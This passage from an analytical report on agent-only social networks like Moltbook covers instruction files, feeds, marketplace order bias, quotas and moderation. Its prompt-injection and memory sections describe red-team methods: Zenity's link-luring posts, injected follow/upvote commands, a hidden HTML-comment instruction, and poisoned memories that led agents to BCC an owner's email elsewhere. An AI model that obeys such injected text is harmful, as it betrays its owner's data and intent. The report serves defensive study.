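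The interval in an instruction file is only advice, because the timer runs on the owner's computer. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites Eziz's finding that posting times did not reliably show Moltbook's four-hour cycle. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running at the end of their study. For at least 99 of them, the median gap between actions was under four minutes, and often under one minute, so a 30-minute timer did not set their pace. An operator that wants a minimum gap between visits has to make the server refuse requests that come too early.

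### Six changes to the files

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared consecutive snapshots and found six changes during the period covered by their 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. They compared the seven days before each change with the seven days after, except for the last change, which had only four days of data afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | What changed in the files | What happened afterwards |
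|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, with 20 seconds between comments | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Heartbeat interval cut from 4 hours to 30 minutes | Median wait for a first comment rose from 36.2 to 51.2 seconds; share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limit of 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community in an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell 88%, from 32.91 to 3.96; communities per agent fell from 1.42 to 1.04 |
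| 14 February | Sentence forbidding crypto promotion in the General community | Crypto posts there fell 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Verification puzzle added to skill.md; advice on following relaxed | Posts rose 160%, from 12,176 to 31,629 a day; share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | heartbeat.md rewritten, from eight steps to four | Posts fell 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

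They conclude that hard constraints change behaviour at once, while agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist. The six changes are weak evidence for this, but it is plausible, since an agent works through its checklist on every visit but may rarely consult a reference document. If true, it would be very useful to designers.

The main problem is the lack of a control group. Moltbook changed the files for all agents at once, so nobody knows what the agents would have done under the old text. The changes also came so close together that the comparison period for each one contains at least one other change. A shutdown of about 44 hours at the start of February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents, falls within the comparison periods of the first three changes. Activity was also fluctuating sharply for other reasons, especially the wave of token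 transactions that peaked on 9 February.

That wave probably explains the strange result of the shorter heartbeat. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that agents responded faster after 5 February, but in their figures the median first comment came 15 seconds later than before. The share of posts with any comment fell by almost two thirds, most likely because the site was filling up with lines of token data that no agent had reason to answer.

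### Testing the hard constraints

The comment limit added to the files on 31 January is their clearest example of a hard constraint, but it had no visible effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that an influx of new agents hid the effect in the averages. A simpler explanation is that some accounts could exceed the limit. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that four accounts posted 118,199 comments on 5 February, when the limit would have allowed them 400. Either Moltbook's servers did not enforce the rule or these accounts had a way around it. A limit stated in an instruction file is therefore not enough to show that a hard constraint existed.

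The limits on new agents raise a similar doubt. New agents averaged 3.78 first-day posts before 8 February and 3.57 afterwards, although the limit was three. The limit may have been timed from registration and the averages from an agent's first post. In that case, an agent that registered in January and first posted in mid-February would have been free of the limit on the day counted as its first. Otherwise, the limit did not apply to every new agent.

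Almost all of the 88% fall came from comments. Subtracting posts from total actions gives about 29 comments per new agent before the change and 0.4 after it, far below the 20 that the rule allowed. The limit could have caused this drop if a few accounts had been posting thousands of comments on their first day while most posted none. But in the same dataset, comments on the whole site fell from a peak of 2.2 million a day in early February to under 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February. The rule cannot explain that fall, because it applied only to newcomers and established accounts also commented less. The number of newcomers also nearly tripled, from 24,478 to 68,629, and many of them may have been scripts that posted token transactions and never commented.

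The 83% fall in crypto posts is even weaker evidence of the new rule's effect, because posts on other topics fell by 79%. Crypto posts made up 40.5% of General before 14 February and 35.7% after it, which implies that the community's total fell from about 59,400 posts a day to about 11,700. If the crypto share had stayed the same, there would have been about 4,700 crypto posts a day instead of 4,167, so the change in share accounts for only about 3% of the decline. The share fell further, to 15.1% in the week before 25 February, which may be a delayed effect of the rule or the end of the token wave. It then jumped to 53.1% with the rule still in place.

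Zerhoudi and colleagues call this rule a content filter and count it as a hard constraint, but the change they found is an instruction to agents: "Do NOT post cryptocurrency promotion, NFT, or financial spam in m/general." By the usual definition, an unenforced instruction is soft guidance. Moltbook may have added a filter on its servers at the same time, but the snapshots cannot show whether it did.

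Most posts from the week before 25 February had passed verification, so the puzzle was in use before skill.md mentioned it. Both periods in the comparison therefore had the puzzle, and comparing them cannot show its effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the relaxed advice on following helped spam spread, which is possible, but they have no data on what the agents saw in their feeds.

### Testing the soft guidance

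The March rewrite provides the best evidence that soft guidance works. Zerhoudi and colleagues credit the 48% fall in posts directly to a new sentence, "Do NOT post just because it's been a while," which was advice that no server enforced. Yet their summary calls the rewrite a "volume suppressor" and groups it with the hard constraints. Sorting the changes by whether they worked makes their conclusion about soft guidance true by definition.

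The sentence may not have caused the fall either. Posts had more than doubled in the week before the rewrite, to an unusually high level, and the 17,616 posts a day after it were still 45% above the figure for 18 to 25 February. The crypto share of General also fell, from 55.2% to 48.4%, so token posts declined at least as much as other posts, although scripts that post token data probably don't read advice about when to post. A surge seems to have been ending, and the new sentence may have contributed to the fall.

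The same rewrite also tested whether agents follow explicit steps. It made replying to activity on an agent's own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. It also added an instruction to upvote every post or comment the agent enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. Four days may be too short to judge the effect, especially on replies, but in the only case that could be measured, turning advice into a step has so far had little or no effect.

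Simulations allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can run the same agents with different prompts. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes a simulated social network whose agents were unrealistically active. Prompts that encouraged more realistic behaviour moved activity away from posting and towards likes and replies, even though no rule prevented the agents from posting. The strongest of these prompts asked agents to reason before choosing an action. The effect would probably be smaller on an open platform, where agents have owners with plans of their own, but it is evidence against the view that agents ignore guidance.

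Server limits are safer than written instructions for preventing behavior, such as flooding, that would cause harm even if only a minority of agents did it. Only the server can stop a script that never reads the instruction file. Designers can use written instructions for habits, where partial compliance is still useful.

An operator could settle much of the remaining uncertainty with an experiment that outside researchers can't run. It could randomly split accounts into two groups, serve each a different version of the heartbeat file, and compare how often each group posts and replies. The groups would still influence each other, because agents in both read the same feed, but counting each agent's own actions would limit this problem. The operator should also log separately when a limit is added to the instructions and when the server starts enforcing it, since Moltbook's outside observers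 had to guess.

### Examples and suggested topics

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 831,889 of the posts they collected, or 63.4%, went to the General community. The rest went to 5,399 other communities, with a median of two posts each. In every snapshot, the sample request for creating a post had General as the community. An agent that copies the sample and changes only the title and text will post there.

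Automated token transactions, rather than attempts at conversation, made up 64.1% of the posts in General. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculate that General's share of all posts would drop to about 23% without these, but they leave the token posts in the total. Removing them from both numbers gives General about 38% of the remaining posts, which is still very high for one community out of 5,400.

The sample request is a likely cause, but the name "General" attracts miscellaneous posts anyway, and no version of the file had a different example for comparison. Since the example is easy to change, an operator can leave its community field blank, or list several communities and ask the agent to choose the closest match. Either change would also give scriptwriters one less obvious place to dump data.

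Posts on Moltbook's suggested topics seem to have done well with readers. Li identified 5,585 posts that matched the suggestions in skill.md, about 2.5% of a sample of 226,938. They covered life as an AI, advice on tricky problems, and things the agent had done for its human. These posts received an average of 38.16 upvotes, 4.9 times the average of 7.74 for other posts, and 1.4 times as many comments.

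The comparison does not show that the suggestions caused the votes. Only 16.6% of the matching posts were promotional, compared with 52.5% of the others, and agents may simply vote less for advertising. This can explain only part of the gap, because even if promotional posts had received no votes, the non-promotional posts would have averaged about 46 upvotes among matching posts and 16 among the others, still a ratio of 2.8. The age of the posts may matter too. The phrase "my human", which also appears in the file, occurred in 17.2% of content before the shutdown and 4.4% afterwards. If the suggested topics were similarly concentrated in the first days, those posts had longer to collect votes and fewer competing posts. A few very popular posts could also raise the average substantially.

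Moltbook's suggestions to agents take only a few lines of text, so even a modest benefit would justify them. But outsiders may think the resulting behaviour is spontaneous, as happened when newspapers reported on agents discussing "their humans". If an operator publishes its prompts with dates, researchers can check whether a behaviour was prompted.

### The order of the feed

An agent can respond only to posts it has seen, and on a busy platform it sees very few. Wilson and colleagues had their agents request the 25 newest posts. The data of Zerhoudi and colleagues show an average of about 32,800 posts a day, and at that rate 25 posts appear in about 66 seconds. An agent that checks every 30 minutes would therefore see less than 4% of the posts made since its last visit.

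This may partly explain why the median time to a post's first comment was 55 seconds, which Zerhoudi and colleagues treat as a sign of always-on automated responders. If many agents read a short list of the newest posts, a post that gets no comment in its first minute or so has left the list and will probably never get one. A chronological feed also rewards frequent posting, since an account that posts a hundred times takes a hundred places. Ranking by votes avoids this, but the votes may carry little information, which is also a problem for the reputation system. A random sample of the past hour's posts would give each post an equal chance, but it would still favour accounts that post more unless the operator limited each account to one place in the sample.

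Li found that agents on Moltbook met mainly through the feed. Of 67,836 first contacts between pairs of agents, 85.9% came from a comment on a new post with fewer than ten upvotes, and 0.8% came from a mention. Most posts have fewer than ten upvotes, so an agent commenting at random would usually pick one. The rarity of mentions is therefore better evidence than the 85.9% figure that agents seldom seek each other out.

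*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that feedback from the community and contact with other agents had little effect on what agents on Moltbook posted later. The content of their posts apparently depended on the model or the owner's initial prompt. An operator can use the feed to choose which posts get attention, but it probably won't teach agents a new style or subject.

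*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), one of two simulations that isolate the effect of ranking, found that moving news up the feed had the largest effect. Agents engaged with news 4.46 and 4.67 times as often as under two other interventions, because their activity was concentrated at the top of the feed. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll and scan, whereas a language model receives the whole feed as one text and gives more weight to some positions in it. The study could not separate the effect of a post's rank from that of its place in the prompt, but rank and place are normally the same on a platform whose agents read the feed through an API.

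The EASE study compared a chronological feed with a recommender system, which picks posts for each account. When agents could take at most 12 actions per round, the feeds produced no clear difference. With a limit of 20, agents took 16.91 actions on the recommended feed and 15.60 on the chronological one, about 8% more. The lower limit had hidden the effect because agents on both feeds were reaching it. The difference narrowed or disappeared when the prompts asked for more realistic behaviour. An operator that tests a new ranking under a tight rate limit could wrongly conclude that ranking doesn't matter.

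### Listing order and response order in marketplaces

Order matters more when an agent spends money. Bansal and colleagues used a simulated market in which each customer's agent searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid for one. They tested separately whether a business gained from appearing first in the search results and from sending the first proposal.

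The order of the search results made little difference to which business the stronger models chose. When three identical businesses swapped places, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the business listed third 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

With every model, agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely accepted the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the most balanced result, GPT-4.1 agents hiring contractors accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. The agents seem to have taken the first acceptable offer without waiting to compare, so a business in such a market would gain more by responding faster than by offering a better price.

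The bias costs customers money only if a later offer would have been better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that it often would have been, because agents that saw more search results made worse purchases. When the number of results rose from three to 100, consumer welfare (the value customers got from their purchases minus the prices they paid) fell 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was, and with a longer list, the first replies were more likely to come from unsuitable ones. A marketplace for agents should therefore probably return a few good matches instead of everything that fits, although this gives the search system more power over who gets business.

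Later experiments support the finding about listing order. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels and repeated each with the options swapped. Five models, all small, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, picked the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 weighed price and quality, but some still favored one position, and the most extreme of them chose the first-listed hotel 80.7% of the time. Because the model saw all the options at once, the test does not show whether newer models still accept the first proposal to arrive.

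Kireyev points out that a platform controls nearly all the bookings of a model that always picks the first option. An operator that sells the top position has a reason to keep such agents on the platform. One protection is to shuffle equally good matches on each request and publish the rule. An auditor can check for remaining bias with the method in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), which randomly changes the positions of eight products, their "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" labels, and their prices and ratings across 500 scenarios per product category. Because the changes are random, any consistent shift in what an agent buys must come from one of these factors.

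The first offer can also affect the price. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), simulated buyers and sellers posted offers in a shared market. Opening offers from the side that moved first varied widely, but the other side's opening offers clustered around the first offer, though those agents were free to ignore it. An agent that opens quickly with an extreme price could therefore shift the negotiation in its favour.

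A marketplace could reduce both effects by holding proposals for a fixed period and then delivering them together in random order. The customer's agent would compare a list, which the stronger models handle well, and no business would gain by answering in one second instead of thirty. Where both sides make offers, the operator could keep the opening offers sealed until everyone has submitted one. The delay would hardly matter to a customer booking a hotel room for next month, but one who needs a taxi may prefer to take the first acceptable offer.

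## Write permissions and what other agents do with the text

An opening offer in a market can shift the price because another agent reads it and reacts. Anything an agent writes on a platform can influence whoever reads it, so the operator has to decide which write actions to allow, for which accounts and how often.

Moltbook grants most write permissions through a single API key. Copies of its instruction file on Playbooks and in OpenSkillIndex's *Awesome-omni-skill moltbook* include requests for posting, commenting, deleting a post and opening a community. Apidog's *How to Use Moltbook API for AI Agents* also lists a request for removing a community's moderator. The table rates the main write actions that a platform can offer.

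| Write action | Whom it reaches | Can the operator undo it? | Can the operator check it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Agents that open the thread | The text, but not its effect on agents that have read it | Yes, by holding it back |
| New post | Agents that fetch the feed while the post is on it | The text, but not its effect on agents that have read it | Yes, by holding it back |
| Edit to a post | Everyone who reads the post afterwards | Yes, if the server keeps the old version | Yes, if edits go through the same check as new posts |
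| Deletion of one's own post | Later readers, and authors of replies that lose their context | Yes, if the server hides the post instead of erasing it | Yes, with a short delay |
| New community | Few agents at first | Yes, by closing it | Yes, and there are far fewer requests than for posts |
| Moderation of others (removing or pinning posts, appointing moderators) | Everyone in the community | Mostly, if the server logs each action | Yes, by asking a second moderator |

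Deleting a post does not remove it from the agents that have already read it, and agents on Moltbook read new posts soon after they appear. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, of the posts that received any comments, 52.3% had one within a minute and 80.6% within five minutes. If a post gets comments, a moderator who takes an hour to remove it will usually be too late to stop other agents from responding.

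Edits need tighter limits than new posts, because an author can post a harmless text that passes every check, attract readers and then replace it. An operator can prevent this by allowing edits only in the first few minutes after posting or by checking each new version. Creating a community is less dangerous, but most agents have little use for it. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47.3% of the communities in Moltbook's first nine days became inactive within an hour of being created.

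### Prompt injection

A person has to be persuaded to act on a harmful post, but an AI agent may obey it as an instruction. This is called prompt injection, and it happens because a language model receives its instructions and strangers' posts as one text and can't reliably tell which parts are orders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* calls the risk structural on a network of agents, because one agent's output becomes another's input. Agents also have tools, and one that runs on its owner's computer may be able to read files, send email and run commands.

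The best-documented case on Moltbook comes from Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. Zenity sells security for AI agents, and its researchers wanted to know how many agents they could get to visit a web page. A successful attempt went as follows:

1. One of Zenity's accounts published a post, usually in the General community, about a project to link agents in a "mesh". The text contained a link to a server that Zenity controlled.
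2. On its next heartbeat, an agent requested the 15 newest posts, and Zenity's post arrived in the model's input with the other 14.
3. The model chose to open the link, and the agent's software sent the request.
4. Zenity's server recorded the internet address that the request came from. It returned a harmless page, but it could have returned further instructions for the model to read.

How agents responded to a post depended heavily on its wording. Zenity tested drafts by inserting them into saved copies of Moltbook's feed and showing these to its own agents, which ran GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. The agents mostly ignored simple injections and skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. They responded to first-person stories, open questions and anything about agent configuration. In less than a week on the live site, posts of this kind drew more than 1,600 visits from over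 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. Other agents also republished variations of the posts.

Following links is a normal part of reading a forum, so opening one doesn't show that an agent obeyed anyone. The number of addresses is also only a rough count of agents. Zenity showed that a stranger can choose what many agents read next, but did not test on the live site whether the agents would then do something harmful. Zenity had earlier used an injection against OpenClaw to install a lasting backdoor.

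The method also works outside forums. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes an attack through GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The attacker plants instructions in an ordinary-looking public bug report, and a programmer's agent reads them as part of fixing the bug.

### How common injected instructions are

In the most widely cited measurement, *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) of the Norwegian institute Simula examined 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January, about 45% of those then on the site. They found instructions aimed at agent readers in 506 of them, or 2.6%. One account had written 60 posts, 59 of them duplicates, asking "AI agents reading this" to upvote the post and follow another account. Another 28 comments contained ready-made API commands, 17 of them from a single account. One command would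 have used the reader's own key to make the reader follow the attacker.

Other counts differ mainly because they define an attack differently. *Agents in the Wild*, which used a longer stretch of the same archive, found 15,915 attacks among about 483,000 posts and comments, and classed only 3.7% of them as prompt injection, or about 0.1% of all content. The study counts API commands separately, and they make up another 61.5% of the attacks. The two categories together are about 2.1% of content, close to the Simula figure. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a self-published paper by a master's student, gives a much higher rate of 10.07%, probably because it counts more kinds of text.

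These figures are counts of suspicious text, some of which is harmless. One example of prompt injection in *Agents in the Wild* is a post that described a fault in Moltbook's voting system and included working code to exploit it. The post was dangerous, but it was closer to a bug report than to a hidden instruction.

There is less evidence on how often agents obey attack posts. *Agents in the Wild* found that 4.9% of the replies to these posts complied, 7.5% warned others or objected, and 17.0% discussed the post as an interesting idea. Replies are a poor measure of obedience, because an agent can claim to have done something it hasn't, or obey a post without replying. But attackers don't need a high success rate. If 5,000 agents read a post and 1% obey it, 50 agents do what the attacker asked.

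People who watch the site may not see the attack. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) lists ways of hiding instructions on ordinary web pages, such as one-pixel-wide elements or undisplayed text. One Moltbook post contained a test instruction in an HTML comment, which browsers don't show, asking any agent that found it to reply with the word "pineapple" and its username. Moderators should therefore inspect the raw text that the API returns instead of the web page.

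### The database exposure of 31 January

Write permissions in an API offer little protection if somebody can write to the database directly. Moltbook kept its data in Supabase, a hosted database service that answers requests over the web. A site that uses Supabase normally includes a public key in its pages to identify the project. The key is safe to show to anyone if the site has set up row-level security, rules that determine which rows of each table a requester may read or change. Moltbook had not set these rules, so the key gave every visitor the powers of an administrator.

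Wiz published a detailed account of what its researchers did. Times are in UTC.

1. They browsed Moltbook as ordinary visitors and within minutes found the public key in a script that the site sends to every browser.
2. They used it to ask the database for the names and API keys of three agents. With row-level rules in place, the database would have returned an empty list or an error. It returned the keys.
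3. Error messages and a query tool revealed the names of other tables. In total about 4.75 million records were open, including private messages.
4. They contacted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 and reported the fault at 22:06. By 23:29 Moltbook had closed the tables of agents, owners and administrators, and by 00:13 those of messages, notifications, votes and follows.
5. At 00:31, an hour after the first fix, they discovered that anyone could still edit any post. They tested this by replacing the title and text of a live post, without logging in.
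6. Moltbook blocked these edits at 00:44. The researchers then found more open tables, one of which held 29,631 email addresses from a waiting list for developers. Moltbook closed the last of them at 01:00.

The first fixes stopped people from stealing keys but left write access open, which was more dangerous. Moltbook's posting limits applied only to requests through its API, so edits made directly in the database bypassed them. An attacker could also have edited a post that was already popular. The heartbeat instructions told agents to fetch the "Hot" list, and Zenity later found posts that had stayed near the top of it for more than 17 days. One edit to such a post could have shown an instruction to most active agents within hours.

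Nobody has published evidence that an attacker did this. But another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently, so it was not hard to discover. Closing the tables did not disable keys that somebody had already copied, which is probably why owners had to reconnect their agents after the shutdown in early February.

### What agents remember from a visit

A post can affect an agent long after the visit if the agent saves what it read to its memory. OpenClaw agents keep long-term notes in text files, which the software loads at the start of each session. Zhang and colleagues tested whether false claims from a forum could reach these files and change later answers. The posts contained misinformation but no instructions.

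The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook and ran five agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 with different personalities, such as bold, cheerful and skeptical. Nine scenarios covered software versions with known security holes, fictional financial services with hidden faults, and academic papers that don't exist. An agent read a misleading post during a heartbeat, and the researchers later asked it for advice on that subject. An attack counted as successful if the agent recommended the bad option without mentioning the risk.

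When asked the question in the same session, the boldest agent was misled in 61% of runs and the skeptical one in 17%. Comments that all agreed with the post had more influence than a moderator's name on the post. This is a problem for platforms because one owner with several accounts can fake agreement more easily than moderator status.

In the next test, the user chatted with the agent about other things and asked it, more or less firmly, to save its notes. The researchers then started a new session and asked for advice. They also repeated the test with the misleading post among 19 harmless ones. The table gives the results for agents without web search.

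| Request to save notes | Saved, one post | Misled later, one post | Saved, 1 post in 20 | Misled later, 1 post in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Request to review the session and update the memory file | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

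The last column is the best guide to a real forum, where an agent reads a whole feed. Its highest figure, 17.8%, is still a serious rate for an attack that needs one post and some supporting comments. The figure is imprecise because five agents and nine scenarios give only 45 runs per cell. It represents eight runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. Web search reduced the measured rate to 11.1%.

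Without a request to save, no false claim reached long-term memory (first row). The danger therefore depends on how often the owner asks the agent to save, although OpenClaw can also save notes by itself when a session grows long. The tests used one small model and a version of OpenClaw from 24 January, before a change that removes some heartbeat records from the session.

A later study suggests that a stronger model doesn't solve the problem. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted false but harmless-looking rules in emails, chat messages, forum posts and marketplace listings, which an OpenClaw agent read during a legitimate task. The agent then received an unrelated task in a new session. In one scenario, an email presented an extra address as a standing recipient, and the agent later sent blind copies of its owner's email there. In another, a developer forum post named a different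 source of information, and the agent used it in all 30 trials. Across the four scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the attacker's aim in 97 of 120 trials, and scheduled sessions were about as vulnerable as those started by a user. As in the one-post test above, the attacker chose content that the agent was sure to read, so these rates are higher than a busy forum would produce.

Agents can also pass on what they remember. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent an idea and a drive to spread it, and let it message five teammates working on a coding project. They counted an agent as infected if its memory file ended up clearly advocating the idea. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread among most of the models they tested. A call for AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those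 running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The researchers had to evolve the wording over many generations to make it spread, and they consider the present risk real but limited.

### Quotas per key, per owner and per thread

A quota limits how much text one party can put in front of other agents. Moltbook's files allowed 100 comments a day per agent, which the server can count by API key. An owner with 88 agents, the average in the exposed database, could therefore write 8,800 comments a day and put them all in one thread.

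| Cap | Daily total for an owner with 88 agents | Most in one thread |
|---|---|---|
| 100 comments a day per key | 8,800 | 8,800 |
| 100 comments a day per owner | 100 | 100 |
| 3 comments per thread per key, no daily cap | unlimited | 264 |
| 3 comments per thread per owner, no daily cap | unlimited | 3 |
| 100 a day and 3 per thread, both per owner | 100 | 3 |

A cap per key is the easiest to enforce, but it gives people a reason to open more accounts. Moltbook allowed an established account one post every 30 minutes, so Zenity's researchers opened several accounts, waited a day for the stricter limits on newcomers to end, and published from all of them in parallel.

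A cap per owner removes that advantage but can be harsh on honest owners, since someone with 88 agents could have each write only about one comment a day. An operator could instead let the daily allowance grow slowly with the number of agents, for example 100 comments for the first agent and 10 for each additional one. The owner of 88 agents would then have 970 comments a day, 11% of what the cap per key allows.

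Identifying an agent's owner is harder. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to Moltbook agents, only eight of which had more than one agent. They conclude that Moltbook has no bot farms, but one person can open many X accounts. *Agents in the Wild* reports signs of coordination, such as numbered names, matching activity times or identical posts, in 3,734 of 27,269 agents. The largest operation published the same token transaction 2,411 times under 136 names. A cap on comments per X account would have been stricter than a cap per key only for the eight owners with more than one agent. It would have helped only if Moltbook had also stopped unclaimed accounts from posting, or made them share a small allowance.

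Limiting how many comments each participant can post in a thread keeps one agent from dominating the conversation. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 39.5% of the threads with comments, a single agent other than the author wrote more than half of them. That figure overstates the problem, because the median thread had only two commenters, and an agent that writes the only comment has written all of them. But in 58,747 threads, such an agent had written at least five comments. A cap of three would have prevented those cases without affecting most agents. The cap should apply to each participant and not to the thread as a whole, since an attacker could use up a shared limit and shut everyone else out.

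A limit on requests cannot replace any of these. Ayan reports that Moltbook's limit was about 100 requests a minute, which would allow about 144,000 comments a day if every request were a comment. Quotas also work only if the server enforces them, and Moltbook's apparently did not do so for every account. The most active account that Zerhoudi and colleagues tracked took 58,995 actions in at most 40 days, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions.

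### Defences and their costs

An operator controls its servers but not the computers that agents run on, so the agents' owners have to apply some of these defences themselves. Reid and colleagues describe the same problem for companies, whose controls depend more on others as their agents move further into shared or open environments.

Least privilege means giving each key only the permissions its task needs. An agent's heartbeat needs permission to read, comment and sometimes post. Deleting posts or appointing moderators could require a separate key, which the owner keeps away from the agent. If an injected instruction then led the agent to try to delete everything, the server would refuse the request. Least privilege takes owners some effort, and many will choose the broadest key to save time. It also doesn't stop injected instructions to upvote, follow or comment, because every agent needs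 those permissions.

The best evidence that servers should check permissions is how often agents fail to check them. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) tested whether agents would make unauthorised requests after reading misleading reports from other agents. Helping agents check the evidence and the scope of the permission reduced these requests without harming legitimate tasks, but 15% of cases still ended in a violation. The paper concludes that the service must compare each request with the permission actually granted.

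Short-lived keys limit the damage from a leak. If Moltbook's keys had expired after an hour, any key copied before the agents table closed at 23:29 would have been useless by 00:29, and Moltbook might not have needed to reconnect every agent. This works only if the secret that agents use to obtain new keys is stored separately. Agents that visit every few hours would also have to renew their key on each visit. No one has published a test of the benefit on an agent platform. Like signed requests, short-lived keys don't help against prompt injection.

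Delayed publication gives the operator time to check a new account's posts before anyone reads them. Moltbook already holds posts back until the sender solves a verification puzzle, although a version of the instruction file reproduced by LM Studio exempts "trusted agents and admins". But the puzzle tests only the sender, so a delay that included a check of the content would probably work better, though nobody has tested one on Moltbook. A delay also slows conversation for honest newcomers. The server must date each post from its release, because a post that enters a fast feed already an hour old will never appear among the newest. A patient attacker can wait until the account is no longer new, as Zenity's researchers did. Moltbook's first-day caps, which may have reduced newcomers' activity, have the same weakness.

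An edit history keeps every version of a post, with the time of each change and the key that made it. It shows which agents read which version and lets the operator restore the original, but it doesn't prevent an attack. Wiz's test edit shows the benefit of being able to restore a post. The researchers could not undo their change once Moltbook had blocked write access, and Moltbook deleted the post. The operator has to store the history where an intruder with access to the posts cannot alter it, and needs a way to erase passwords and personal data from old versions when an author wants them removed.

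A platform can mark posts as untrusted data by having the API return them in a field labelled as other members' text and using the instruction file to tell agents not to obey anything in that field. This takes little effort, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before anything else, made it almost immune to them. Agents may give a platform's instruction file less weight than the system prompt, which the owner controls. In the study of misleading reports between agents, showing the recipient where a report had come from increased violations. A label that names the source may make a message look more trustworthy, so an operator should test the wording before relying on it.

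Stronger versions enforce the separation in software. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a design with two models, in which the model that can take actions never sees untrusted text and so cannot obey it. The guarantee fails if the software mislabels a stranger's text as trusted, and hiding too much text makes the agent less useful. The design suits tasks that don't depend on what strangers wrote. A forum agent has to read posts to answer them, so its owner would have to limit the model that reads them to little more than commenting.

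ZoneClaw applies a similar idea to memory. It divides an agent's notes into the owner's fixed policy, trusted notes and unverified claims. One process reads outside content and can write only to the unverified claims. Another checks each claim against the policy and the trusted notes, and adds it to the trusted notes if it passes. The processes that plan and act never see unverified claims. In 480 trials with four models, attacks succeeded 372 times without a defence and 6 times with ZoneClaw, while the agent completed the user's task in 458. This is the strongest result for any defence described here, but the same team designed the attacks and the defence. Owners would have to install it, since a platform can't reorganise an agent's memory.

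Filters scan posts for signs of an attack and block or flag the suspicious ones. Riegler and Gautam recommend looking for hidden tags, API addresses and commands, and flagging accounts that publish the same text more than three times. Such a filter would have caught the account with 59 duplicates. Filtering takes little compute, but it mainly catches crude attacks that capable models already ignore. Zenity got past Moltbook's ban on duplicates by varying the tone and structure of its posts. The false claims in the memory experiments contained nothing for a filter to detect, and *Utility Under Attack* (2026) found that poisoned memories without a recognisable payload passed content screening.

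Filters also block harmless posts, and on a forum where agents discuss programming and security, many harmless posts will contain commands. Suppose that 2.6% of posts carry an injection and that a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 1,000 posts, it would flag about 23 attacks and 19 harmless posts, so nearly half of the flagged posts would be harmless. At 20,000 posts a day, it would wrongly flag about 390 each day. An operator could reduce the harm by holding flagged posts for review instead of deleting them, and by applying the strictest rules only to new accounts.

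## Voting and reputation

Forums for people leave much of the filtering to their members, who vote on what they read. The votes rank posts so that readers see the better ones first. Upvotes show authors approval and raise their reputation scores. Members can also punish abuse, because enough downvotes hide a post and lower its author's score.

Ranking works only if voters read the posts and can tell good ones from bad ones. Rewards work only if authors want approval enough to write differently. Punishment depends on voters caring about the forum, since they gain nothing by downvoting. All three require the voters to be distinct people, because one person with many accounts could otherwise decide any result.

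Moltbook copied its voting system from Reddit. *MoltNet* (2026) defines a post's score as its upvotes minus its downvotes, and karma as the accumulated approval for everything an agent has written. An agent has no reason to want karma unless its owner or its instructions give it one. Li, Li and Zhou found that community feedback hardly changed what agents posted, which suggests that karma was a weak reward on Moltbook.

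### How agents voted on Moltbook

The 1.3 million posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected had 3,156,630 upvotes, or 2.4 each on average. The most upvoted post had 7,858, and 53.9% of posts had none. Agents voted on comments far less, and 97.3% of the 6.7 million comments had no upvotes. There is no comparable figure for Reddit, where many comments also go unnoticed.

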